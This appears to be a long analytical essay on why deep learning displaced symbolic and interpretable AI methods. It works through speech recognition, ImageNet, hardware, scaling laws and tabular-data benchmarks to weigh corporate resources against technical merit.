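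According to *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, Green's (2026) review of the historian's book, Li finds that IBM's researchers adopted techniques that required large amounts of data before they had enough of it, because the company needed a market for more powerful computers. The techniques then created a demand for data. This reverses the usual assumption that large datasets came first and methods for using them followed. Li's finding fits the theory of complementary assets well, since a company that sells computing gains from any method that uses a lot of it.

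James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, were using the same statistical model as IBM at about the same time. This hidden Markov model treats speech as the audible result of a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word. It gives a probability to each move from one state to the next and to each noise a state might produce. Leonard Baum and colleagues had worked out much of the mathematics in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre serving the US government. Jelinek judged the Bakers' system, Dragon, clearly the best to come out of ARPA's programme, and IBM hired both before they had their doctorates. Statistical speech recognition would therefore probably have developed without IBM, although with less text and slower machines.

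IBM's work was also part of an earlier change, in which hidden Markov models replaced handwritten rules. These models are not deep learning, because their designers decide what the states stand for. IBM showed that a simple program with a great deal of data could beat an elaborate one. This was still a minority view in 1988, when the group submitted its first machine translation results to a conference and an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science".

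IBM's advantage in data did not last long either. Its translation system learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA to organise a large American collection of text. He thought a university should hold it, because the owners of texts would charge a company as rich as IBM too much. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributes speech and text to researchers.

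### Why DARPA wanted a single score

The US government did more than IBM to spread statistical methods. In the mid-1980s, after a lapse of about ten years, DARPA programme managers Allen Sears and Charles Wayne revived the agency's support for speech research through benchmark contests. Liberman calls this approach the "common task" in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*.

Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Wayne had little choice, because no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. For years researchers had ended each grant by declaring its problems solved, and had then proposed something more ambitious. Reviewers in computational linguistics rated papers from their own school of thought highly and others poorly. According to a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's 1980s computing programme,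 cited by Koch and Peterson, some programme managers could not judge the work they paid for, so they watched how nervous the speakers were and how the other grant-holders reacted. An official could use a score, such as the percentage of words a system transcribed correctly, to compare two projects without understanding either, but the score left out qualities that are harder to measure, such as whether anyone could follow the system's reasoning.

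Koch and Peterson's account of the first contest has become the usual one. In 1987 BBN, a research contractor in Massachusetts, entered a statistical system, a hidden Markov model, and narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system. The next year five more teams joined, and the statistical approach won easily.

The government's own records make the 1987 result look much less conclusive. David Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, which supplied the test material. His *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988) reports that BBN's system was tested on four speakers, who read 25 sentences each, and had been trained on their voices. Carnegie Mellon's system, ANGEL, had the harder task of recognising speech from ten unfamiliar speakers, who read different sentences. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) adds that each team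 could choose its own grammar and scoring software. The organisers first set a single test for both kinds of system in June 1988, using 300 sentences read by 12 speakers.

Carnegie Mellon's next system is better evidence that the statistical approach was stronger. About a year after the first contest, the university reported results for SPHINX, which also had to recognise unfamiliar voices. Lee, Hon and Reddy built it on hidden Markov models and added some knowledge of speech (*An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*). In *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (1989), Lee, Hon and colleagues reported a word accuracy of 96% on a 997-word vocabulary with a grammar that limited which words could follow one another, and 82% without the grammar.

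SPHINX did not need a company's private data. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* lists its training material as 4,200 sentences by 105 speakers, all from a collection that Texas Instruments had recorded for DARPA's programme. BBN needed even less data. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reports training the system on 28 minutes of speech from each of eight people, less than four hours in all. IBM had more data than anyone, but its rivals could manage without it. In speech recognition, then, small public datasets and a government sponsor were enough for statistical methods to displace rules.

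### Neural networks outside the main centres

Neural networks returned to favour in the late 1980s, after three university researchers, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published their 1986 paper on backpropagation. According to Communications of the ACM, the revival took place largely outside the leading American centres of AI. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto, partly because American computer scientists were involved in the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. He later led a research network supported by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that receives public money. Other groups worked in Montreal, New York and Lugano, Switzerland.

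One large company, the telephone firm AT&T, made an important contribution. Yann LeCun joined its research arm, Bell Labs, in 1988 and developed networks there to read handwritten digits. These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns a stroke in one corner can recognise it in another. The US Postal Service supplied the training data. By the mid-1990s the technology was good enough for banks, and at one point it read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had nearly the same design.

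AT&T can therefore fairly claim some credit for the origin of deep learning, but it also funded research on rival methods and did not favour neural networks over them. Vladimir Vapnik joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1990 and developed the theory behind support vector machines there. In the following decade, these replaced neural networks as the fashionable method because they were easier to train and had better mathematical guarantees.

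Neural networks also needed faster computers, and the video-game industry supplied them. A graphics chip has hundreds of small processors that draw different parts of a picture at the same time. Training a network consists largely of multiplications that can also run at the same time. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, released software called CUDA in 2006 that let programmers use the chips for other work. Understanding AI reports that this went badly at first, with Nvidia's share price down 70% by the end of 2008 and downloads of CUDA declining for three years after 2009.

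By 2006, researchers at Microsoft had sped up convolutional networks about fourfold by running them on graphics chips. The larger gains came from universities. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University reported that graphics chips could train large networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano used gaming graphics chips to set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits in 2010, and won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011.

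Nvidia's chips were essential, but the company sold them to anyone and did little to attract deep-learning researchers as customers. In 2009 Hinton told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. When he then wrote to the company to ask for a free one, it refused.

Before 2012, large firms made their main contribution to deep learning in speech recognition. Hinton's students had shown in 2009 that deep networks could identify the sounds of speech unusually well, and some of them went on to work with Microsoft, IBM and Google. In November 2012, researchers from Toronto and the three companies published *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. In one of the paper's tests, on a public collection of telephone conversations called Switchboard, a deep network trained on 309 hours of speech got 18.5% of the words wrong. The older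 statistical method got 27.4% wrong with the same data and needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%.

Before the famous image contest, these firms had helped show that deep learning was useful. But the neural network matched the older speech recognition method with less than a sixth of the training data. A firm that wanted to exploit its advantage in data had no special reason to prefer a method that reduced the data its rivals needed.

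### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet collection at Princeton University in 2007 to gather pictures of every kind of object a person commonly meets. She was not thinking about neural networks at the time. She had already built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had seen recognition programs improve with larger and more varied data. For ImageNet she took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, an academic database of English words, and found candidate pictures through Google's image search.

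Li first planned to have students check the pictures, but she and a doctoral student, Jia Deng, calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Instead they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Three workers looked at each of the 14 million images, and the job took about two years. Li moved to Stanford in 2009 and released the collection the same year. The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1.4 million of the images in 1,000 categories.

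Each program in the contest could make five guesses about a picture, and the organisers counted an error if none matched the label. Teams using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. The first was from the Japanese electronics company NEC and the University of Illinois, and the second was from Xerox's research centre in France. Corporate laboratories were competing using the older method shortly before a university team beat it.

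The 2012 winner, AlexNet, came from Hinton and two graduate students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. It had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as a network LeCun described in 1998. The team trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that launched at about $500 each. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between the two. Training took five to six days.

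AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. It reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily. The runner-up also averaged the predictions of several programs, but these relied on image features that researchers had designed by hand.

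### Google's 16,000 cores

Google's deep learning research project, later called Google Brain, began in 2011 with Andrew Ng, who was still a professor at Stanford, among its founders. In 2012 Quoc Le, Ng and colleagues published *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which described a network with about a billion connections. They trained it for three days on 10 million still images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The images were unlabelled, but one unit in the network came to respond to human faces and another to cats. After further training with labels, the network correctly identified 15.8% of pictures from about 22,000 ImageNet categories, up from a previous best of about 9%.

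Within a year, a Stanford group had trained a network of the same size on three machines in a couple of days, which suggests that this kind of research didn't require a very large company. Adam Coates and colleagues, in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* (2013), linked ordinary servers, each with four graphics chips, over fast network connections. With 16 machines, they could train a network of 11 billion weights.

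| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Main processors | 16,000 general-purpose cores | 12 graphics chips |
| Connections or weights | About 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days |

*Wired* magazine estimated the difference in cost as $1 million against about $20,000, while Nvidia, which had an interest in the comparison, put it at $5 million against $33,000. The two groups weren't independent, because Ng took part in both and one of the Stanford paper's authors worked at Nvidia. The Stanford group also benefited from knowing that such a large network could work.

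Even so, the comparison greatly weakens the argument that deep learning needed a large firm's computers in 2012. Google's data centres were full of general-purpose processors, so its researchers found a way to train networks on them. That equipment influenced how Google's staff worked, but most of the field followed Toronto and Stanford in using graphics chips.

### When the companies bought in

After AlexNet won, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no products so that a larger company could buy it. Google bought it within months for $44 million. The Chinese search company Baidu set up a deep-learning institute in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun that December to start its AI laboratory. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, reportedly for at least $400 million. Ng left Google Brain and joined Baidu a few months later.

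Except for Google's own project and the work on speech, these investments followed the result that made deep learning famous. The prices also suggest that the firms lacked important expertise. Google already had the data and the computers, but it paid $44 million for three people who knew how to use them for neural networks.

The image contest results show how quickly the balance changed. The figures below are for recognising the main object in each picture, and the 2012 and 2013 figures are for systems trained with some extra images.

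| Year | Winning team | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Deep network | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up founded by a New York University graduate | Deep network | 11.2% |
| 2014 | Google | Deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | Deep network | 3.6% |

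Deep networks had already won the contest twice before Google won in 2014. Universities could still compete that year, and a group at Oxford came second with an error rate of 7.3%. But large firms set the records from then on, so 2014 is a reasonable date from which to look for entrenchment.

### Corporate money for rules

Several of the companies with the most data and computing power spent heavily on symbolic AI, which they should have neglected if those resources naturally lead companies to deep learning. In the early 1980s a group of American computer and electronics companies, alarmed by Japan's national computing programme, set up a research consortium in Texas called MCC. In 1984 it hired Douglas Lenat to lead Cyc, which tried to write down common sense as explicit rules and facts, such as that dead people don't buy things. Lenat expected that a program with enough of this knowledge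 could learn the rest by reading.

Cyc became an independent company in the mid-1990s and continued for decades with commercial and government customers. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, it took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to assemble about 30 million facts and rules. Cyc found some practical uses but never began to learn on its own as Lenat had hoped it would. Few approaches to AI have been supported for so long. But $200 million over forty years is only $5 million a year, far less than large firms have spent on deep learning since 2012, so Cyc can't show what symbolic AI would have achieved with equal investment.

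DARPA and its contractors also backed symbolic AI in the 1980s, when businesses hoped to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists. Koch and Peterson describe an investment boom that collapsed because each piece of knowledge had to be coded by hand and the programs failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. The collapse came decades before any large firm had a stake in deep learning.

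IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, combined handwritten rules with statistical learning. It analysed the grammar of a clue, searched a large store of documents for possible answers, and scored each answer on many tests. Some tests used handwritten rules or databases of facts. A statistical model trained on old clues then weighted the scores. The system ran on 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores, which gave it much more computing power than AlexNet would use the next year.

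IBM had done more than any other company to promote learning from data, and it had plenty of data and computers, but its best-known AI project, Watson, did not rely on a deep network. IBM kept backing the Watson brand for years. In 2014 it announced a new Watson division with a budget of $1 billion, and it then spent several billion more on companies with medical data. It agreed to sell most of the health-data business in 2022. IBM's experience shows that a firm could have every resource named in the origin version and still back a different approach. Watson's commercial disappointments are weak evidence about interpretable methods, since much of the trouble lay in adapting a quiz program to hospitals.

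Google also invested in both approaches. In May 2012, a month before its network for recognising cats made the news, it launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of 3.5 billion facts about 500 million people, places and things that its search engine could use to answer questions directly. Explicit facts like these are essentially symbolic AI, and they were valuable to a search company for the same reason that its data was.

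### What the dates leave open

This history contradicts the strong form of the origin version, in which incumbents' private data and computers produced deep learning's victory. Whittaker is right that data and computing power had changed more than the techniques, but AlexNet, the decisive case, used a dataset from a university project and two gaming cards bought from a shop. The firms with the most data and computing power were mostly working on other things or had only just begun working on deep learning.

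Companies probably brought the breakthrough forward indirectly, since Li built ImageNet using Google's search engine and Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and it would have taken much longer without them. Understanding AI points out that LeCun could not have collected enough images in the early 1990s, even with a large enough computer. But the companies did not help by choosing neural networks. Every team in the contest, including those using support vector machines, could use the same pictures, and the neural network stood out for how much it gained from them.

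The answer also depends on when deep learning is considered to have become the leading method. In image recognition this happened in 2012 or 2013, before the large firms had done much, but in language it happened later and firms were more important. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google showed in 2013 that a network could learn useful relationships between words, without human labels, by predicting words from their neighbours. In 2017 another Google team introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer compares all the words with one another at once. This suits graphics chips, although doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

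The transformer depended less on Google's data and computers than one might expect. The Google team that introduced it trained its largest model for three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics chips, using public collections of translated sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working mainly at the University of Montreal, had introduced the central idea, attention, in 2014. A well-funded university group could probably have done the same work. Google's advantages were a large team of deep-learning researchers, many of whom might otherwise have been at universities, and the means to train much bigger transformers once the first one worked. By then Google was choosing among kinds of deep learning, and the alternatives to deep learning had already lost most of their support.

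## What technical merit means when methods need different resources

Whether the alternatives to deep learning deserved to lose support depends on what counts as merit. A method's ability to improve with more data and computing power is itself a technical property, so the claim that the alternatives lost for reasons other than merit rests on a false opposition between merit and resources. Similarly, tall traditional wheat tends to fall over when farmers fertilise it heavily, whereas short modern varieties put the extra nutrients into grain. This difference between the plants is real, even though fertiliser companies gain from the switch to short varieties and a farmer without fertiliser may do better with the tall kind.

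### Three comparisons

In an equal-resources comparison, researchers give each method the same data, computing power and tuning effort, then check which makes fewer mistakes. This is the usual laboratory test, but "the same" can mean different things. For example, two methods with equal budgets may get very different amounts of computation, because graphics chips speed up some methods far more than others.

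Comparing methods using the data and computers available at the time shows what researchers could achieve with them. This helps us judge whether they chose sensibly.

An equal-investment comparison considers how good each method would be if it had received the same money, talent and years of research, including work on its software and chips. The premise of comparable performance depends on this comparison, which nobody can carry out directly.

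Suppose a readable method and a deep network both learn to sort pictures, and let n be the number of training examples in thousands. Their error rates are:

readable method: 12% + 8%/√n

deep network: 2% + 38%/∛n

The first number in each formula is the error that remains however much data the method gets. The second part shrinks as examples accumulate.

| Training examples | Readable method | Deep network |
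|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 14.5% | 19.6% |
| 38,000 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 100,000 | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.3% | 5.8% |

Each row compares the methods with equal resources, yet the better method changes at about 38,000 examples. A laboratory with 10,000 pictures should choose the readable method, and one with a million should choose the network. If typical datasets grow from the smaller size to the larger, a whole field could switch methods even if no one had a new idea or ignored merit.

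Suppose ten years of research on the readable method would have cut its permanent error from 12% to 4%. The curves would then cross at about 6 million examples, and only the owners of very large collections would prefer the network. But if the research had cut the permanent error only to 11%, the crossing would move only to 53,000. We can't tell from the table which would have happened.

### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

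Two well-known essays draw nearly opposite lessons from the history of AI. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods able to use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and "by a large margin". He bases the argument on the falling cost of computing. If the cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. But researchers, he says, tend to work as if the amount of computation were constant, in which case adding expert knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program. Adding it is satisfying and helps at first, but later the gains level off and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from faster machines.

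Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. Sutton also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rule-based ones. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with networks that have only a few built-in assumptions.

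These examples make a strong case against writing knowledge into programs by hand, the practice that made symbolic systems readable, but they do not establish the triumph of deep learning. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. Search is among the oldest techniques of symbolic AI, and the 1997 chess program did not use a neural network. Decision trees and Bayesian networks can learn from data too, and the essay is a much weaker argument against readable methods like these.

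Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, emphasises the luck involved when a method suits the available hardware and software. Her main example is neural networks, whose long wait for suitable hardware she calls the "lost decades". The software didn't suit them either, because LISP and Prolog, the favourite languages of AI researchers in the 1980s, were designed for manipulating symbols and logical rules. The available hardware and software therefore favoured the more readable symbolic approach for many years before they favoured deep learning.

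Sutton and Hooker differ most over what computation is. Sutton treats it as a single resource that gets cheaper for everyone, so for him the best method is the one that uses it most effectively. Hooker's account implies that particular operations get cheaper, depending on which chips people decide to build. A method that needs other operations gains little, and its poor results may discourage people from building a chip for it.

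On both accounts, large AI firms seem not to have driven the events of 2012. Engineers had designed graphics chips for video games, so any advantage the chips gave neural networks was unintended. Hooker's concern fits the following years better, because companies began to design chips specifically for deep learning. She gives the example of capsule networks, a design that Hinton and colleagues published in 2017 to represent the parts of an object and how they fit together. Its unusual calculations ran slowly on chips meant for conventional networks, which made it hard to test whether the idea was any good.

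*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to today's hardware, which suits transformers so well that researchers may neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it word by word. But text diffusion and capsule networks are both forms of deep learning, and neither is readable in the strict sense. Hardware that suited more methods might therefore have led to a greater variety of systems that were still opaque.

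### What scaling laws measured

Studies of scaling laws measure the kind of improvement Sutton described. Nguyen explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that these laws relate a network's loss at the end of training to the network's size or to the amount of data or computation used. Loss measures prediction error. A language model's loss is higher when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

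The relationship is a power law, so multiplying the resource by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early estimates in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that when the network was large enough, loss was roughly proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the amount of training text. Ten times as much text therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.80, a hundred times by 0.65, and a thousand times by 0.52. Each tenfold increase adds ten times as much text as the one before but reduces the loss by less.

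As Nguyen points out, these laws have held across many orders of magnitude, so researchers can predict a large model's final loss before paying to train it, although the exact form of the laws is still being revised. This predictability helps a company decide how much to spend. It is also a technical advantage over a method whose next improvement depends on somebody having a good idea.

However, a scaling law for one kind of model does not show how other kinds would perform with the same resources. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network. The LSTMs were about as good at predicting words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The comparison is useful, but both models are deep networks, and the study did not include decision trees, Bayesian networks or rule-based systems.

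*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, found that better network designs lowered the error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, but did not seem to change how steeply it fell as data increased. If other families of methods behave the same way, extra research on an interpretable method could have lowered its error without making it fall any faster as data increased. The study covered only deep learning, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to doubt that investment alone would have been enough to make interpretable methods competitive.

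Loss also doesn't measure whether people can follow or check a model. According to Nguyen, researchers used to need a good understanding of an algorithm to improve it, but now they can often improve a network by adding data and computing power. Understanding the network remains a separate and less certain project.

### Could other methods have used the same machines?

Koch and Peterson acknowledge that other families of models could not make as much use of graphics chips or large datasets. Before those resources became available, they say, the main families were all "reasonably competitive" in accuracy. This describes the crossing curves in words. They thereby concede that deep learning was better, at least in accuracy, with the resources available from 2012 onwards. The lack of a major new idea, which they emphasise, doesn't alter this, since an old method can be the best one.

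*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes a similar argument about benchmarks but goes further, calling large-scale deep learning "uniquely" good at accuracy. Neither work shows that the other methods would have stayed behind if researchers had put the same effort into adapting them.

Much of the problem was technical. Support vector machines are harder to scale than neural networks because of how they are trained, not because of any company's preferences. Training a support vector machine in its standard form with a curved boundary involves comparing every example with every other one. That makes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 pictures, and about 1.4 trillion for the 1.2 million training pictures in the ImageNet contest. Storing the results for ImageNet at four bytes each would take nearly 6 terabytes, while AlexNet's two graphics cards had 6 gigabytes between them. A neural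 network can work through its examples in small batches, so doubling the data roughly doubles the time for each pass without requiring more memory.

But researchers had already found ways around the obstacle. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht showed that a program could transform the data using random calculations and then find a flat boundary. This gives nearly the same result as a curved boundary without comparing every pair. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, most of them at IBM, used this approach to match deep networks on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded speech (*Kernel Methods Match Deep Neural Networks on TIMIT*, 2014). Programmers later adapted ensembles of decision trees to graphics chips as well.

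Koch and Peterson's remark therefore fairly describes the methods as they stood in 2012, but it doesn't prove that the limit was permanent. The success on TIMIT is some evidence that investment could narrow the gap, but the task was small, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary is also a method people can't follow. An example would support the premise of comparable performance only if it involved a method people can follow and a task as demanding as recognising varied photographs.

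### What a single score leaves out

So far, merit has meant making fewer mistakes, but researchers used to credit methods for other strengths too. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning required a program to reach an acceptable error rate, with high probability, from a limited number of examples and in reasonable time. Vapnik's theory behind support vector machines linked good predictions to simplicity. Koch and Peterson recount that Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation in addition to test results.

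A benchmark normally fixes the dataset, so it can't show how each method would have done with less data. In the example of crossing curves, a contest with a million pictures would show an error of 12.3% for the readable method and 5.8% for the network, but not that with 10,000 pictures the readable method was ahead, at 14.5% to the network's 19.6%. Like DARPA's early scores, the results also wouldn't show whether a person can follow the reasoning. Contestants usually have the same data but may use as much computing power as they can afford, so part of a method's apparent advantage may be due to its sponsor's budget.

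Popularity can raise scores too. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a recognised method attracts more follow-up research and tuning, which improve its results, and that researchers may mistake the improvement for inherent superiority. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a feedback loop in which scoring by accuracy favoured deep learning. Deep networks are opaque, which made it harder for researchers to evaluate work in other ways, so they relied even more on the scores.

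Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) develop the criticism in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one function and later became useful for another. Jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become useful in unexpected ways, but only if somebody keeps working on them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" because work that scores badly now may not continue long enough for anyone to find a use for it.

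One of their examples is the switch from neural networks to support vector machines, which made sense given the benchmark results of the time, but those results were misleading. Another is translation, where neural systems existed in 1997 but statistical systems stayed ahead until data, computers and training methods had improved enough. A new method has to compete with programs that have been tuned for years, so its developers must do much of the same supporting work before anyone can compare them fairly.

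The paper's other main argument applies more directly to interpretability. Whether a system is interpretable or safe enough depends on standards that people have to agree on, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird, which has a right answer regardless of who judges it. Decades of experience suggest that benchmark scores track real progress in capability, but Lotfi and colleagues see no such record for interpretability or safety. Adding an interpretability score to the leaderboard would therefore be risky, because researchers might perfect whatever was easy to measure.

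Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the objection that all their examples of neglected ideas eventually succeeded, and that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species because they don't know which will turn out to matter. That is a good reason to support a variety of methods, but it can't show that any particular interpretable method was as promising as neural networks, which recovered after years out of fashion.

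There is also a good scientific case for benchmarks. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks give large technology companies an advantage. But it points out that the ranking of models tends to hold from one dataset to another, even when the scores do not. Models that do well on CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely do well on ImageNet too. Researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy pictures from the web that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

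This makes it unlikely that the winning networks came out ahead only because of which pictures were chosen. It doesn't settle how they compare with other families of methods, because the ImageNot experiment ranked neural networks only against one another, by accuracy. The rankings may also no longer be as stable. According to the essay, adding weak models to the combined tests now common for language models can change the order of the top models.

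### Tables as a test case

Data in tables is a useful test of whether companies' enthusiasm for deep learning can outweigh performance. Each row might be a customer or patient, and each column an age, an income or a test result. Companies have enormous numbers of such tables. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026), written by two Google researchers, lists predicting which customers will leave and detecting fraud as typical uses. Yet for years the standard tools for this kind of data were ensembles of decision trees.

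The most successful kind is gradient boosting. Suppose a program has to predict rents and starts by guessing the average, £1,000, for every flat. It then builds a small tree to predict the errors, and finds that flats in the city centre cost on average £200 more than the guess. It adds a fraction of that difference, say £20, to its predictions for those flats, then builds another small tree to predict the remaining errors. After hundreds of rounds, the prediction for each flat is the starting guess plus all its corrections.

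A person can read any one of these trees but can hardly follow the sum of a thousand. Tree ensembles therefore aren't interpretable in the strict sense, and their history is mainly a test of the claim about resources. Large firms developed both tree ensembles and neural networks for data in tables. XGBoost, the best-known boosting program, came from the University of Washington, but Microsoft developed a rival, LightGBM, and the Russian search company Yandex developed another, CatBoost. Google researchers published TabNet, a neural network for such data, in 2019.

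In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on tables with about 10,000 rows. They tried many settings for every model and took into account the effort this tuning required. The trees were more accurate, even without counting the networks' longer training time.

The researchers then altered the data to find out why. Adding useless columns harmed ordinary networks more than it harmed trees. Smoothing sudden jumps in the quantity to be predicted harmed trees more. A tree can easily represent a rule such as "income above £30,000", whereas networks tend to learn gradual changes. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) adds that trees train quickly and cope well with missing values and with columns of different types. Practitioners in this period were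 therefore using the method that worked better, despite corporate interest in deep learning.

The gap had closed by 2025. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, tables that did not represent a real prediction task and others with quality problems. It compared 16 models, training about 25 million versions of them. CatBoost came first when each model used its best single setting, but neural networks were the strongest on average when several settings of the same model were combined.

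TabArena did not give networks and trees equal computing power, since most of the leading networks ran on graphics chips and the trees on ordinary processors. Erickson and colleagues call the contest a "false dichotomy", because a combination of trees and networks beat either alone. In their view, practitioners mostly stayed with trees because the tree software was better written and maintained. If so, deep learning lost Hooker's lottery in this case.

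On small tables, a network called TabPFN was already well ahead. It began at the University of Freiburg in Germany, and some of its creators later founded the company Prior Labs. Most programs learn from scratch on each new table. TabPFN is a transformer that was trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, each with its own random relationships between columns. It learned to predict missing answers in each table from the other rows. Given a real table with some known answers, it fills in the rest without further training.

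The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the latest handles a million and ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena. The strongest competitor outside this new class of pretrained models is RealMLP, also a neural network, and TabPFN-3.5's best version beats it in 96% of comparisons. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 beats CatBoost 91% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a smaller but clear advantage across 49 datasets, with an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost.

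Tree-based models still perform better on some important data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN-3, the previous version, on medical records. In the table below, higher scores are better.

| Data | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

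TabPFN-3's lead on the first two datasets is within the reported margins of variation, while XGBoost's lead on the intensive-care records is well outside them. Prior Labs also finds that tuned combinations of simpler networks still outperform TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and on tests where the new rows come from a later period or a different group, such as another hospital.

The reversal between 2022 and 2026 shows that comparing methods with equal resources at one date can be a poor way to predict how well they will later perform. Researchers kept working on neural networks for tables while trees were more accurate, and the networks eventually overtook them. This makes the premise about equal investment more believable in general, but the method that benefited was deep learning. It also used the transformer, which came from research on language, while a readable method for tables would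 have had fewer advances to borrow.

TabPFN's training is harder to reconcile with the idea that deep learning prevails because of incumbents' private data. The model learned from artificial tables, and even the latest version has only 220 million weights, far fewer than large language models have. Google released its own pretrained model for tables, TabFM, in June 2026, three years after the Freiburg group presented the first TabPFN. On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5 is rated 84 points higher than TabFM, which corresponds to winning about 62% of direct comparisons, and it takes a tenth of the time.

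## What publication records show about industry and research topics

In the main study of whether AI research narrowed as deep learning spread, the variety of topics grew for about five years after 2012 and then levelled off. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers and received about twice as many citations. This fits the claim that large firms entrenched deep learning, but it fits equally well with companies and leading universities moving early to the method that worked best. Paper counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

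### Measuring variety

Klinger and colleagues measured thematic diversity, or how widely and evenly research covers distinct topics. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. Authors file each paper under one or more categories. The researchers started with the nearly 89,000 papers in the four categories closest to AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, statistical machine learning, and neural and evolutionary computing. They then added papers from other categories if their abstracts used AI vocabulary unusually often.

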